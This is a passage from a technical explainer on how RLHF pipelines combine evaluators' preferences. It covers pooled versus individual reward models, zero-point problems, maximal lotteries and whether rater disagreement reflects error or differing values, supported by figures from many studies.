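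Raj (2026), in *PEBS*, offers some discouraging evidence on this from the PRISM dataset. The study asked how 1,394 people used a 0–100 rating scale. It first trained one reward model on pooled preferences and then fitted a line for each person:

person's rating = slope × shared reward + offset

The offset reflects how generously the person rates overall, and the slope reflects how far apart they place good and bad responses. Raj tested whether age, gender, region, education, political orientation or fluency in English explained the fitted slopes and offsets. After correction for multiple tests, only the link between gender and the offset remained significant, and it accounted for less than 2% of the variation.

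Personal calibration did improve the predicted ratings. Because most people had given few ratings, Raj pulled each person's line towards the population average. The personal estimate gets the weight

τ² / (τ² + V)

where τ² is how much people differ and V is the uncertainty in this person's estimate. Using Raj's figures for the offset, someone with five ratings gets a personal weight of about 51%, and someone with 50 gets about 91%.

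The typical error fell by 8.6%, from 25.5 to 23.3 points. Adjusting the offsets alone reduced it by 7.5%, so most of the improvement came from learning who was generous and who was harsh. On a separate dataset of harm ratings, the error fell by 9.7%. The method needed at least five ratings per person to beat the population line, and it made predictions worse for 28.1% of people. Raj warns that pulling estimates for people with few ratings towards the average could hurt under-represented groups if their members tend to have fewer ratings.

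This kind of calibration does not improve the ranking of responses. When a person's slope is positive, their line ranks responses exactly as the shared reward does, and measured ranking accuracy was 68.34% with or without personal calibration. If the developer averages the calibrated ratings, the offsets add the same constant to every response's score and the slopes only rescale the gaps between scores. Taking the minimum rating also leaves the order unchanged when every slope is positive.

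Eldagla and colleagues found that a person's own fitted reward predicted their choices in PRISM no better than a stranger's. PRISM therefore seems to contain clear differences in how people use a rating scale, but existing methods have learned much less from it about which responses each person prefers. The demographic result is also about scale use, so it leaves open whether demographics predict preferences on particular topics, such as religion or politics.

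Even perfect predictions of everyone's choices would leave some information missing, because comparisons don't fix a zero point for anyone's rewards. Suppose one evaluator prefers A by 5 points and another prefers B by 1. These comparisons are consistent with the second evaluator's rewards all being much higher than the first's, or all much lower. If they are higher, the lowest reward for either option is the first evaluator's, so the minimum rule picks A. If they are lower, it picks B.

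Shirali and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, only a weighted sum of individual rewards avoids depending on each person's arbitrary zero point. A developer who wants to protect the worst-off therefore needs ratings with a shared zero, or some other assumption that supplies one. Averaging works without a shared zero but still requires a common unit. Someone whose choices are very consistent may have strong preferences or may just be careful, and choices alone reveal only the product of preference strength and care.

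### Using graded answers before training the reward model

Information about evaluators can also be useful before any reward model exists. *Granular feedback merits sophisticated aggregation* tests this with the answers 39 crowdworkers in Thailand gave to 1,020 questions about social attitudes. One question was how comfortable they felt discussing politics with relatives of different generations at holiday gatherings. They answered on an 11-point scale from −5 to +5.

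The researchers divided the crowdworkers into groups of 20 and 19. They took answers from some of the 20 and tried to predict how the 19 had answered, using two methods. The simple method averaged the known answers and pulled the result towards a typical distribution. The learned method trained a small neural network on all the scores, with a fixed input for each person.

Averaging loses information because it predicts how many people score at or below a given value using only whether each known answer is at or below that value. It treats a 2 from someone who usually gives negative scores the same as a 2 from someone who usually gives a 5, whereas the network can learn that the first person is harsh and adjust for it.

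There was little to adjust with yes-or-no answers, and the network needed about 17 people to match the simple method with 18. It matched the simple method's prediction of the full distribution with 44% fewer people on five-point scales and 54% fewer on 11-point scales.

Another comparison used losses modelled on RLHF, which measure how well a method predicts the share of people on each side of the scale. On these losses, the network needed 29% fewer people with five-point answers and 36% fewer with 11-point answers, so the scale helped even though the final target was close to a simple vote share.

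Many RLHF projects already collect the detail this method needs but drop most of it before training. When evaluators judged two responses equal, some projects left out the pair. WebGPT, an OpenAI system that answered questions by searching the web, counted the tie as half a vote for each response.

The learned method requires extra scores, because the network must be trained on examples that a second group has also answered. The researchers imagine 10,000 questions on a five-point scale. Averaging 20 people's answers to each question takes 200,000 scores. The network needs only 14 people per question, plus another 20 people on 1,000 training questions, for a total of 160,000 scores. Counting the training data reduces the saving from 29% to 20%.

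It is unclear whether this would carry over to RLHF. The crowdworkers described their own attitudes rather than comparing responses. The study also had every person's answer to every question, whereas an RLHF evaluator usually sees a small part of the dataset. The researchers suggest indicating to the network which answers are missing or, if most are missing, providing information about the question and the evaluators instead. In the second case, the network would have to generalise from evaluators' features, much as an individual reward model does at the rating stage.

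## How the choice of stage changes the reward

The stage at which a developer combines judgments can change which response earns the higher reward. For example, Siththaranjan and colleagues describe a college-aid chatbot that can either tell students about Pell Grants or leave the information out. They suggest that 80% of users might be high-income, but don't put a number on how much anyone gains or loses. Suppose leaving the information out is better by 1 for those users, while including it is better by 10 for the low-income 20%.

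### One case, three rewards

If everyone chooses according to the Bradley-Terry model, high-income users pick omission 73.1% of the time and low-income users pick it about once in 22,000 comparisons. The vote share for omission is therefore

0.8 × 73.1% + 0.2 × 0.005% = 58.5%

and pooled training fits a reward gap of ln(0.585 / 0.415), or 0.343, in omission's favour.

At the ranking stage, a large jury drawn from the same users votes for omission, and the developer keeps only the majority label. Every label for this pair favours omission, so a larger reward gap always lowers the loss. The loss falls from 0.31 at a gap of 1 to 0.007 at a gap of 5 but never reaches zero, so the gap keeps growing until training ends or a penalty on large rewards stops it.

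If the developer has learned every user's reward correctly and averages the rewards at the rating stage, omission's average reward minus inclusion's is 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 10 = −1.2, so inclusion wins.

The last two columns of the table show how often the trained language model would omit the information if the reference model omitted it half the time.

| Procedure | Gap in favour of omission | Omits, β = 1 | Omits, β = 0.1 |
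|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled training | 0.343 | 58% | 97% |
| Majority label | Grows without limit | Nearly 100% | Nearly 100% |
| Average of individual rewards | −1.2 | 23% | 0.0006% |

Pooled training looks like a compromise between the two groups when β is 1, but at 0.1 its result is hard to distinguish from the result of using the majority label.

The average depends heavily on the low-income students' gap of 10, and it favours inclusion only if that gap is larger than 4. Their gap has almost no effect on pooled training, because these students already choose inclusion nearly every time. Raising it from 10 to 100 would change the pooled gap by less than 0.0001, but it would move the average from −1.2 to −19.2.

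In the original version of the example, people choose without error. Omission then gets 80% of the vote, the pooled gap is ln 4 (about 1.39), and with β at 1 the language model omits the information 80% of the time. The students' gains and losses are the same as before, so the results differ only because of how consistently they choose.

### What the size of a fitted reward means

Averaging makes sense here only if a point of reward means the same thing for both groups. A developer who doubts this could rescale each user's rewards to run from 0 for their least favourite response to 1 for their favourite. Omission then beats inclusion by 0.8 to 0.2. With two responses, rescaling preserves only which one each user prefers, so each response's average is its share of the votes, and averaging at the rating stage favours the response the majority prefers.

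If the original numbers come from choices, there is good reason to doubt them. A reward gap fitted to one person's choices is the logarithm of the odds that they pick one response over the other. Someone who picks omission 73% of the time gets a gap of 1, and someone who picks it 99% of the time gets a gap of 4.6, whether they care more or just read more carefully. If the high-income users picked omission 99% of the time, the average would favour it by 0.8 × 4.6 − 0.2 × 10, or about 1.7, even though the grant information would be worth as much to low-income students as before.

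Large gaps are also hard to measure. In 20 comparisons, a student with a gap of 10 has a 99.9% chance of choosing inclusion every time, and a student with a gap of 4, the break-even value, still has a 70% chance. When a student chooses inclusion every time, the best-fitting gap is infinite, so the penalty on large rewards determines the estimate used in the average.

Rescaling removes the effect of consistency, but it makes the result depend on the other responses. Suppose the developer adds a third response that tells students not to bother applying to college:

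| | Omit | Include | Discourage |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-income users' reward | 1 | 0 | −19 |
| Low-income users' reward | 0 | 10 | −10 |
| High-income, rescaled | 1 | 0.95 | 0 |
| Low-income, rescaled | 0.5 | 1 | 0 |
| Average after rescaling | 0.90 | 0.96 | 0 |

Inclusion now beats omission, although nobody likes the new response and nobody has changed their mind about the other two.

Pooled training has a similar weakness, which appears in real opinion data. Shirali and colleagues examined 1,519 questions from Pew surveys. In 306 of them, changing how often each answer appeared in comparisons could alter the Borda ranking, and in 136 it could change the top answer.

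### Arbitrary zero points

Comparisons also leave each person's zero point arbitrary. The next table gives two versions of the college-aid rewards. In the second, high-income users' rewards are all 1 lower and low-income users' rewards are all 1 higher.

| | Omit, first version | Include, first version | Omit, second version | Include, second version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-income users | 3 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
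| Low-income users | 1 | 11 | 2 | 12 |
| Mean | 2.6 | 3.8 | 2.0 | 3.2 |
| Minimum | 1 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Product (geometric mean) | 2.41 | 2.81 | 2.00 | 1.64 |

Both versions predict the same choices. The mean favours inclusion by 1.2 in each, but the minimum and the product favour inclusion in the first version and omission in the second. A developer who uses the minimum or the product is therefore relying on something the comparisons didn't measure.

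According to the theorem of Shirali and colleagues mentioned earlier, only affine rules avoid this problem. An affine rule is a weighted sum of the individual rewards plus a constant.

The proof starts from the arbitrary constants. Let r₁ and r₂ list everyone's rewards for two responses, and let c list a separate constant for each person. If c must not affect the outcome, the difference between the two combined rewards can depend only on how much each person's rewards differ:

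f(r₂ + c) − f(r₁ + c) = ψ(r₂ − r₁)

Setting c to −r₁ shows that f is ψ plus a constant. So ψ(a + b) = ψ(a) + ψ(b) for any two lists a and b, and the only continuous functions with this property are weighted sums. An increasing function of a weighted sum, such as its exponential, would keep the responses in the same order but change the gaps between their rewards, which matter once training includes the KL penalty.

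The theorem applies to rules that score a response using only people's rewards for that response. It doesn't cover the Borda count, as Shirali and colleagues note, or rescaling rewards to run from 0 to 1, because both also use people's rewards for other responses. For the same reason, adding a response can change the results of either method.

A version of Nash's bargaining rule that Park and colleagues mention is another exception. It subtracts each person's own minimum reward before multiplying. With only omission and inclusion to choose from, each response is somebody's minimum, so both products are zero. The rule is more useful when applied to the language model's average rewards. If the model omits the information with probability p, high-income users gain p above their minimum and low-income users gain 10 × (1 − p). Weighted by group size, the product is highest at p = 0.8, whatever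 units the two groups use. (This ignores the KL penalty.)

The theorem assumes that only people's choices are known. Developers who want to use the minimum or the ordinary product can fairly reply that the zero point is no longer arbitrary if people rate responses on a scale whose points mean the same thing to everyone. But the training method has to preserve that scale. DeepMind's consensus system converted its ratings into pairs before training, which discards each person's zero point. That may be another reason why its welfare functions were hard to tell apart.

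*Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* restores a common scale by using two threshold labels per response. In the experiments, however, an existing reward model or a language model judge supplied those labels, and the thresholds were fixed percentiles of its scores rather than levels whose meaning people had agreed on.

Shirali and colleagues prefer equal weights but accept that the choice of rule is a social and policy question. An affine rule can give disadvantaged people more weight. In the rescaled two-response example, low-income students would need more than four times the weight of other users for inclusion to win. To set such weights, the developer would have to know who is disadvantaged, whereas a rule that takes the minimum automatically protects whoever does worst.

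### When early and late combination agree

All three routes rank responses in the same order if disagreement has the same distribution for every response and is independent across responses. Under this condition, from Siththaranjan and colleagues, a majority always prefers the response with the higher average reward. The routes can still give different reward gaps between responses.

Combining preferences early can also match the average exactly if evaluators report more than which response they prefer. Park and colleagues propose asking each evaluator to give every response a probability that reflects how much they like it, such as 60% for one and 40% for another. The developer pools these reports into one set of probabilities. At each training step, the method draws a preferred response from the pooled probabilities and updates the language model with DPO. The method needs no individual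 reward models.

Park and colleagues prove that pooling probabilities in this way is equivalent to combining rewards if people's choices follow the Plackett-Luce model. This model extends Bradley-Terry to more than two responses by making each response's probability proportional to e^reward. Averaging rewards corresponds to the geometric pool, which takes the geometric mean of people's probabilities for each response and rescales the results to sum to one.

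In the college-aid example, high-income users would report 73.1% for omission and low-income users 0.005%. The geometric pool gives omission odds of

e^(0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 10) = e^−1.2

or a probability of 23%, the same as averaging the individual rewards. The ordinary average of the same reports is 58.5%, which is the pooled-training result. Two developers could therefore combine identical reports at the same point in the pipeline and favour opposite responses.

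The equivalence holds because the logarithm of each reported probability is the person's reward minus a personal constant. The geometric pool averages the logarithms, and the constants cancel when the probabilities are rescaled. The constants don't cancel under the other pooling rules, so the proof assumes they are equal for everyone, on the grounds that everyone's rewards have the same bound. That assumption makes the zero points of different people's rewards comparable.

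The geometric pool is also very sensitive to small probabilities. If the low-income students rounded 0.005% up to 2%, the pool would favour omission, at 50.5%. A single report of 0% would rule out a response, whatever the others reported. Evaluators probably could not report such small probabilities accurately.

### Reward gaps on disputed responses

In theory, pooled training gives a closely disputed pair a small reward gap, while majority labels give it a large one. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested how reward models score such pairs in practice in *Diverging Preferences*. They trained models based on Llama 3 8B on MultiPref and HelpSteer2, two public datasets with several annotators per pair, using majority labels for some models and every annotator's label for others. They then examined 500 held-out pairs from each dataset.

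Training on every label reduced the reward gaps. On MultiPref pairs where no annotator rejected the majority's choice, the model trained on majority labels gave its preferred response an average winning probability of 0.79 (a gap of roughly 1.3), compared with 0.67 (roughly 0.7) for the model trained on every label. But both models gave disputed pairs gaps similar to those of agreed pairs.

The detection scores below measure how well each model distinguished disputed pairs from agreed ones. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing. For the first two models, a small gap counted as a sign of dispute.

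| Training | MultiPref accuracy | MultiPref detection | HelpSteer2 accuracy | HelpSteer2 detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority labels | 66.3% | 0.458 | 68.3% | 0.482 |
| Every label | 64.8% | 0.438 | 67.8% | 0.489 |
| Every label, mean and variance | 66.4% | 0.615 | 68.4% | 0.582 |

The poor detection scores in the second row are consistent with the arithmetic of pooled training, which applies to a pair with many votes that the reward model can fit exactly. Here the models were trained on only a few labels per pair and then tested on new pairs. They may have learned which responses people tend to favour but not which ones they disagree about. Predicting a variance helped, although the model in the last row also learned from annotators' reports of whether each preference was slight or significant.

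These experiments used reward models from 2024. More recent work supports predicting the variance separately. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* explains that a Bradley-Terry model trained on vote shares can represent disagreement only by shrinking the reward gap, which makes a dispute look like a weak preference. On four datasets, including MultiPref and HelpSteer2, the paper's anchored method improved both the reward models and the language models trained with them.

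Two 2026 studies of text classifiers compared early and late combination more directly. *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (2026) trained hate-speech classifiers on majority labels, on vote shares, or on each annotator's labels separately. The third classifier predicted probabilities for each annotator and then averaged them, as a developer might at the rating stage. On disputed posts, all three classifiers matched the majority label about 70% of the time. Predicting each annotator's labels separately did lower the classifier's average confidence from 0.71 to 0.50 when it misjudged the boundary between hateful and offensive posts. The researchers warn that the final averaging can erase minority views that the classifier has learned.

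*Beyond Majority Voting* (2026) had more success by grouping annotators who tended to agree and combining the groups' labels only at the final prediction. This worked better than majority labels or a separate model for each annotator. Both studies used classifiers, which choose among fixed categories, so neither shows how large the reward gaps between chatbot responses would be.

### The cost of forcing three groups into one reward

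In *Procedural Fairness Failures in RLHF from Preference Averaging*, Gopinadh, Kamuju and colleagues (2026) ran a small simulation with 60 raters in three groups of 20. One group preferred concise answers, one detailed and one technical. Raters followed their group's preference 80% to 85% of the time and made 971 comparisons on 20 prompts. The study compared a single reward model trained on all the raters' comparisons with a method that used an algorithm to sort the raters into three clusters and trained a separate reward model for each.

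| Raters | One reward model | Separate reward models |
|---|---|---|
| All | 46.9% | 67.9% |
| "Majority" group | 56.2% | 63.5% |
| First "minority" group | 41.2% | 68.8% |
| Second "minority" group | 40.3% | 73.1% |

Separate models raised accuracy for every group and reduced the difference between the best- and worst-served groups from 15.9 percentage points to 9.6. Despite their labels, all three groups were the same size, so the "majority" can't have done better under the shared model by outnumbering the others. The shared model also did worse than chance overall, which makes it an easy baseline to beat.

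The researchers never combined the separate models into one reward or trained a language model with them, so the simulation doesn't compare the ranking stage with the rating stage. It does suggest that forcing opposed tastes into one reward has significant drawbacks. A developer who averaged the three models would face the same conflict again.

### Graded scores and common scales

*How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking* (Fan, Wu and colleagues, 2026) provides evidence that graded scores can improve a combined reward, though it combines scores across criteria rather than people. In the checklist-based rewards it examines, a language model judge scores how confident it is that a response meets each criterion, and the reward is the average of these scores. The correct ranking puts responses that meet more criteria first.

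With Mistral-7B as the judge, graded scores ranked 75.3% of the groups of responses in one dataset without error. Reducing each score to yes or no lowered that figure to 31.4%, and from 14.9% to 2.3% on a harder dataset. Ties probably explain much of the loss, because yes-or-no scores produce many ties, and a tie between responses of different quality counted as an error.

The judge separated good responses from bad ones more sharply on some criteria than on others, so those criteria had more influence on the average. To correct this, Fan and colleagues used the true answers to rescale the scores so that every criterion had the same average separation. The share of perfect rankings fell from 75.3% to 70.3%, partly because dividing by a small separation also enlarges the random error in that criterion's scores. Rescaling evaluators' scores could cause the same problem, since it would magnify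 the noise from anyone who barely distinguishes between the responses.

Fan and colleagues got better results by limiting how far any one criterion could move the reward. Limiting how far any one person could move it would be a value judgment. In the college-aid example, capping each person's reward gap at any value below 4 makes omission win, and there is no correct ranking to check that result against.

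### Majority cycles and maximal lotteries

Some collective preferences don't fit any single reward. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with three people and three colours. Ana ranks them red, blue, green; Bob ranks them green, red, blue; and Carla ranks them blue, green, red. Two of the three prefer red to blue, two prefer blue to green and two prefer green to red, so the majority preferences form a cycle.

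Pooled training and majority labels on each pair both give the colours equal rewards in theory. Averaging individual ratings does too, if each person's ratings are evenly spaced over the same range. But the rewards could also be equal because nobody has a favourite colour, so we can't tell a cycle from indifference by looking at the rewards.

Small errors in the reward can then determine the outcome. Maura-Rivero and colleagues trained Gemma 2 2B, a small open model, on 2,048 simulated comparisons from this population. After standard RLHF, the model always gave the same colour, which happened to be green in the run they report. Another copy, trained with a self-play method, gave each colour about a third of the time.

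The self-play method approximates a maximal lottery, a voting rule that returns probabilities instead of a ranking. Let M(a, b) be the number of people who prefer a to b minus the number who prefer b to a. The rule chooses probabilities π such that

sum over a of π(a) × M(a, b) ≥ 0 for every response b

This means that no response wins more votes than it loses, on average, against a response drawn at random from the lottery. If one response beats all the others by majority vote, it gets a probability of 100%.

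For the earlier 23-voter jury, the Borda count, instant runoff and ranked pairs each put a different response first, whereas the maximal lottery gives A a probability of 3/11, B 7/11 and C 1/11. C beats A by seven votes and loses to B by three, so its expected margin against a response drawn from the lottery is 7 × 3/11 − 3 × 7/11 = 0.

A developer could reproduce these probabilities with a single reward, but would have to calculate them first. With a uniform reference model, each response's reward would be β times the logarithm of its probability. This reward would rank B above A and A above C, although majorities prefer A to B and C to A. If the developer later changed β, the same reward would produce different probabilities.

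Self-play avoids a fixed reward by judging a response on how often people would prefer it to the model's other responses. In another simulated population, two people ranked the colours red, green, blue and three ranked them blue, red, green. RLHF made the model answer red almost every time, even though three of the five people put blue first. When the researchers removed green, the RLHF model switched to blue. The self-play model favoured blue in both cases.

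A maximal lottery still ignores how strongly people feel. In the college-aid example, most users prefer the answer without the grant information, so the lottery would choose that answer every time.

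## Whether disagreement is error or a difference in values

In the college-aid example, the two groups of users want different things and neither is mistaken. Suppose instead that five evaluators judge which of two responses gives the correct dose of a medicine. Each picks the correct response 70% of the time, independently of the others. The majority is right if at least three of them are:

0.7⁵ + 5 × 0.7⁴ × 0.3 + 10 × 0.7³ × 0.3² = 83.7%

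If 25 evaluators each independently pick the response with the right dose 70% of the time, the majority picks it 98% of the time. A developer who takes a majority vote before training the reward model therefore removes many of the errors that preserving the disagreement would keep. Training on the pooled individual votes, split 70/30, gives a reward gap of 0.85 between the two responses. With a KL penalty coefficient β of 1 and a reference model that gives each response half the time, the language model would still recommend the wrong dose 30% of the time.

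Suppose instead that neither response is more correct than the other, and that 70% of people prefer direct answers while 30% prefer cautious ones. A majority of five randomly chosen evaluators favours the direct answer 83.7% of the time, and a majority of 25 does so 98% of the time. Adding evaluators made the dosage labels more accurate, but here it removes almost all of the minority's preference from the training data. The votes look identical in both cases, so the developer needs other evidence of whether the disagreement reflects error or different values before choosing the stage at which to combine preferences.

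The dosage calculation is an instance of Condorcet's jury theorem, which assumes two options and voters who are equally reliable, better than chance and independent of one another (*Bridging Dependence*, 2026). *Majority Voting and the Condorcet's Jury Theorem* (2020) proves that, if both answers are also equally likely beforehand, no other way of using the votes is more accurate than taking the majority. In *The Majority Vote Paradigm Shift*, Purificato, Bucarelli and colleagues (2025) work out how much annotators can err before majority voting stops being optimal.

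Even when all disagreement is error, a majority label discards useful information. *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers* (2026) gives a formula for calculating the chance that a majority is right from its margin. With evaluators who are right 70% of the time, a 5–0 vote is right 98.6% of the time and a 4–1 vote 93%. A 3–2 vote is right 70% of the time, the same as a single evaluator.

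Evaluators may also share a mistake, for example if a confident tone misleads most of them. *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (2026) gives the variance of the share of correct votes among N voters as

p(1 − p) / N × (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

where p is the chance that a voter is right and ρ is the average correlation between voters. If p is 0.7 and ρ is 0.2, even an unlimited number of evaluators gives a vote share no more stable than that of five independent ones. Moving to the rating stage wouldn't help, because an accurate model of each evaluator would reproduce the shared mistake.

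### Three accounts of what evaluators do

Coyne distinguishes three accounts of an evaluator's role. Under extension, evaluators apply the designers' preferences to cases the designers have no time to judge, so the designers can overrule them. Under evidence, evaluators help the designers learn a fact or what a community believes or prefers. Under authority, evaluators help decide how the model should behave because they represent the public, as a kind of "mini-legislature".

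Coyne doesn't say which stage suits each account. The last column of the table is an inference from the paper's advice on combining labels.

| Account | What disagreement suggests | Coyne's advice | Stage it seems to favour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extension | Some evaluators have misjudged what the designers want | A yes-or-no label is usually enough | Ranking stage |
| Evidence about facts | Some evaluators are mistaken | A yes-or-no label is usually enough | Ranking stage |
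| Evidence about preferences | The community is divided | Keep the share of people on each side | Rating stage, or pooled training with many labels per pair |
| Authority | The public's representatives want different things | Depends on what is fair and legitimate | Either |

Authority is the hardest account to place. Coyne describes majority rule as the default way to settle disagreements, but majority rule is easier to defend when people vote on many issues and sometimes win. At the ranking stage, the voting rule treats each prompt separately, so a religious minority could lose on every prompt about religion without any record that the same people keep losing.

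Coyne also classes jury learning under authority. This method, from Gordon and colleagues in 2022, predicts how each annotator would label an item and lets the developer choose each group's share of the jury, much like the rating stage. But a predicted vote may not have the same authority as a real one, so a developer who cares mainly about legitimacy has some reason to prefer real votes.

The choice of account also affects which evaluators the developer should hire. Checking evaluators against the designers' own answers makes sense under the extension account. Under the authority account, or when the aim is to learn a community's preferences, this check excludes people whose disagreement matters, and combining preferences at either stage cannot recover their views. Coyne adds that vague instructions may cause some disagreement. OpenAI asked InstructGPT's evaluators to ensure that outputs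 were "helpful, truthful, and harmless", but an evaluator could reasonably wonder whether to apply company policy, community standards or their own judgment.

### What evaluators disagree about

*Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), an OpenAI study, measured how often people agreed when comparing summaries, mostly of Reddit posts. Labelers agreed with each other on 72% of the training comparisons, and researchers agreed with each other on 73% of a subset. Where enough labels were available, taking the most common of three labels raised agreement with the researchers from 72% to 77%.

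Independent error and differences in taste would explain these figures equally well. If everyone, including the researchers, independently picks the better summary 83% of the time, two people agree 72% of the time and a majority of three agrees with a researcher 78% of the time. The figures would be the same if neither summary were better and people's tastes split 83 to 17 on every pair.

The effect of discussion is better evidence that disagreement is error. Researchers who talked through the comparisons reached about 95% agreement, and discussion usually corrects a misreading more easily than it changes someone's taste. Still, they were colleagues working towards a shared idea of a good summary. Screening evaluators seems to produce less agreement. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) reports that InstructGPT's labelers agreed with each other only 72.6% of the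 time, even after screening that favoured people who agreed with the researchers.

A close vote can also mean that two responses are about equally good. In *The Impact of Preference Agreement in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Gooding and Mansoor (2023) give an example from the OpenAI data in which 22 people split evenly over two reasonable summaries of a post about a road trip. They trained four reward models on 2,000 comparisons each. The model trained on a mix of close and lopsided votes was the most accurate, and the one trained only on the closest votes was the least accurate.

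With chatbot responses, much of the disagreement concerns style. Zhang and colleagues found opposing preferences in 39% of MultiPref pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2 pairs, not counting pairs where everyone's preference was slight or tied. They then read samples of these pairs and assigned each one or more causes, including the following:

| Cause of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
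| Length | 38% | 44% |
| Format | 20% | 32% |
| Unclear prompt | 20% | 22% |
| Taste in writing | 14% | 22% |
| Errors in a response | 14% | 24% |
| How to refuse a request | 20% | 0% |
| Whether to refuse a request | 5% | 4% |

The researchers agreed only moderately in their classifications, so these percentages are approximate. They still suggest that evaluator carelessness is not the main cause of disagreement. Personalisation could settle many of the disputes over length and format, and a chatbot can ask what an unclear prompt means.

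Expertise doesn't necessarily remove deeper differences. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback in Mental Health* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026), three psychiatrists rated 360 chatbot responses to invented mental-health messages on eight criteria, after a 90-minute calibration session. The intraclass correlation, the share of variation in scores that reflects differences between the responses, ranged from 0.09 to 0.30. The researchers count anything below 0.40 as poor. The psychiatrists disagreed more about responses on suicide than about those on ADHD.

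One psychiatrist gave 92% of the responses a 2 out of 5 for boundaries, and explained in an interview that a high score required an explicit reminder that the chatbot was an AI and not a professional. Another considered it enough for a response to suggest professional help and not claim to be therapy. When the more lenient psychiatrist gave a 4, the stricter one gave a 2 in 163 of 170 cases. Averaging the 4 and the 2 gives a 3, which reflects neither psychiatrist's standard. Some of this disagreement would disappear if the psychiatrists compared responses instead of rating them, because someone who gives nearly every response a 2 expresses little preference among them.

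*Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* looks for differing standards in HateXplain, a dataset of about 20,000 posts, each labelled hateful, offensive or normal by three crowdworkers. The crowdworkers disagreed on 48.7% of the training posts. On 42.6% of 950 disputed test posts, they disagreed only over whether the post was hateful or offensive.

The annotators also highlighted the words that justified their labels. On posts disputed between hateful and offensive, two annotators' highlights overlapped by 0.59 on average when they chose different labels and 0.57 when they chose the same one, where 1 means identical highlights. Annotators who disagreed seem to have noticed much the same words but judged them differently. This makes careless reading less likely, but it doesn't prove a difference in values. People who share a standard but apply it inconsistently would also disagree most about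 neighbouring categories, and the researchers acknowledge that three labels per post can't rule out noise.

### When several responses are acceptable

A forced choice can create disagreement between people who would accept either response. *Hidden Consensus* (Chua, Lee and colleagues, 2026) avoided this by letting 20 Malaysian participants accept as many of three responses as they liked. Three participants judged the responses to each of 107 prompts, on topics such as language, religion and work. On 85 prompts (79%), at least two responses were each accepted by two or more participants. Individual participants accepted more than one response 70% of the time.

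The 79% figure is weak evidence that participants had coherent reasons. They accepted 65% of all the responses they saw, and if they had accepted each one with that probability regardless of its content, about 80% of the prompts would have had at least two majority-supported responses. Their written explanations are better evidence. On the use of Malay in a private company, for example, majorities accepted both a practical answer about office life and one about the tension between national identity and business norms.

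Chua and colleagues argue that choosing a single winner discards responses that most people would accept. An ordinary reward model still scores every response, but it may give two acceptable ones very different scores. A developer could instead collect accept-or-reject judgments and give equal rewards to all responses that a majority accepts. Since these judgments can serve as votes or as ratings, the study is a stronger argument against forced choice than against combining judgments early.

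### Labels without a stable preference

Some labels may reflect the lack of a settled opinion rather than an error or a difference in values. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, draw on decades of survey research showing that people often answer questions on which they have no opinion, giving answers called non-attitudes. People also form preferences on the spot from whatever the question brings to mind, so rewording it can change their answer.

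Ghafouri and colleagues looked for people who had rated the same or very similar material more than once. In PRISM, scores differed by at least 15 points on a 100-point scale in 136 of 683 pairs (20%). In PluriHarms, where people rate how harmful prompts are, 240 of 673 pairs (36%) did. One PRISM participant rated the same reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100. A PluriHarms participant rated one request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems at 100 and a differently worded version at 0.

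The researchers classified 44 inconsistent ratings of identical PRISM content. They judged 25 to be non-attitudes, 14 constructed preferences, four measurement problems such as misreading, and one a genuine but unsettled preference. These proportions apply only to ratings already known to be inconsistent, and they depend on the researchers' judgment of what people could plausibly care about. The PluriHarms analysis covered only seven pairs of prompts.

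Weak preferences seem especially unstable. In the three-day repeat test in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, people favoured the same response again in 74% of cases where they had first called it much better, but in only 59% where they had called it slightly better.

Random answers tend to cancel out in a large vote, but a reward model trained on one person's answers can fit them as a preference. Suppose an evaluator doesn't care whether responses are formal or casual and chooses at random in five comparisons. There is a 37.5% chance that they pick the same style at least four times, and even four out of five implies a reward gap of about 1.4.

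Averaging over many such evaluators removes most of these spurious preferences, but taking the minimum exaggerates them. If 1,000 indifferent evaluators have estimated rewards with random errors of standard deviation 1, the lowest estimate will typically be about 3.2 below the true value. A rule meant to protect the worst-off could then respond mainly to noise. Pulling each person's estimate towards the population average, as in the rating calibration described earlier, would reduce this error.

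Ghafouri and colleagues argue that developers should check whether people have stable preferences before personalising reward models. Unstable answers may help explain why a participant's own fitted reward predicted their PRISM choices no better than a stranger's, though nobody seems to have tested this directly.

Removing inconsistent evaluators risks removing a more permissive point of view along with the noise. In PluriHarms, it changed the majority's verdict on whether a prompt was harmful for 18.6% of prompts, because the more consistent half of participants gave harm ratings about 13 points higher on average. Part of that difference may come from the scale, since someone who rates nearly everything close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering improves reward models.

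### Voting on facts and keeping individuals separate on contested questions

A developer can handle different kinds of disagreement differently. Coyne recommends separate pipelines for different qualities. Evaluators' judgments of accuracy would count as evidence about facts, and their judgments of offensiveness as evidence about community standards. Coyne would give evaluators authority over political controversies and leave tone mostly to the designers. Combined with the inferences in the earlier table, this would mean voting on whether a dose is correct and keeping individual predictions of whether a song lyric is offensive.

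Sorting whole prompts is probably too crude, because an answer about medication can give the right dose in a tone that some people find callous. The developer could ask evaluators about the dose and the tone separately, then take a majority vote on the dose and train individual reward models on the tone. The two rewards then need a common scale. Majority labels can produce very large reward gaps, so the accuracy reward might outweigh everything else, though the developer may want that for a dose. Coyne acknowledges that someone still has to decide how much each quality counts, but points out that a single pipeline also weights the qualities, but implicitly.

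People may also disagree about whether a question is factual. Chua and colleagues use the example of when Malaysia became independent. The answer could be 1957, when the Federation of Malaya became independent, or 1963, when Malaya joined with Sabah, Sarawak and Singapore to form Malaysia. A developer who treats this as a simple factual question and takes a vote could discard a historically meaningful answer. Coyne's example is the 2020 US election, where the winner is a matter of fact but whether a chatbot should take a stance is a question of legitimacy.

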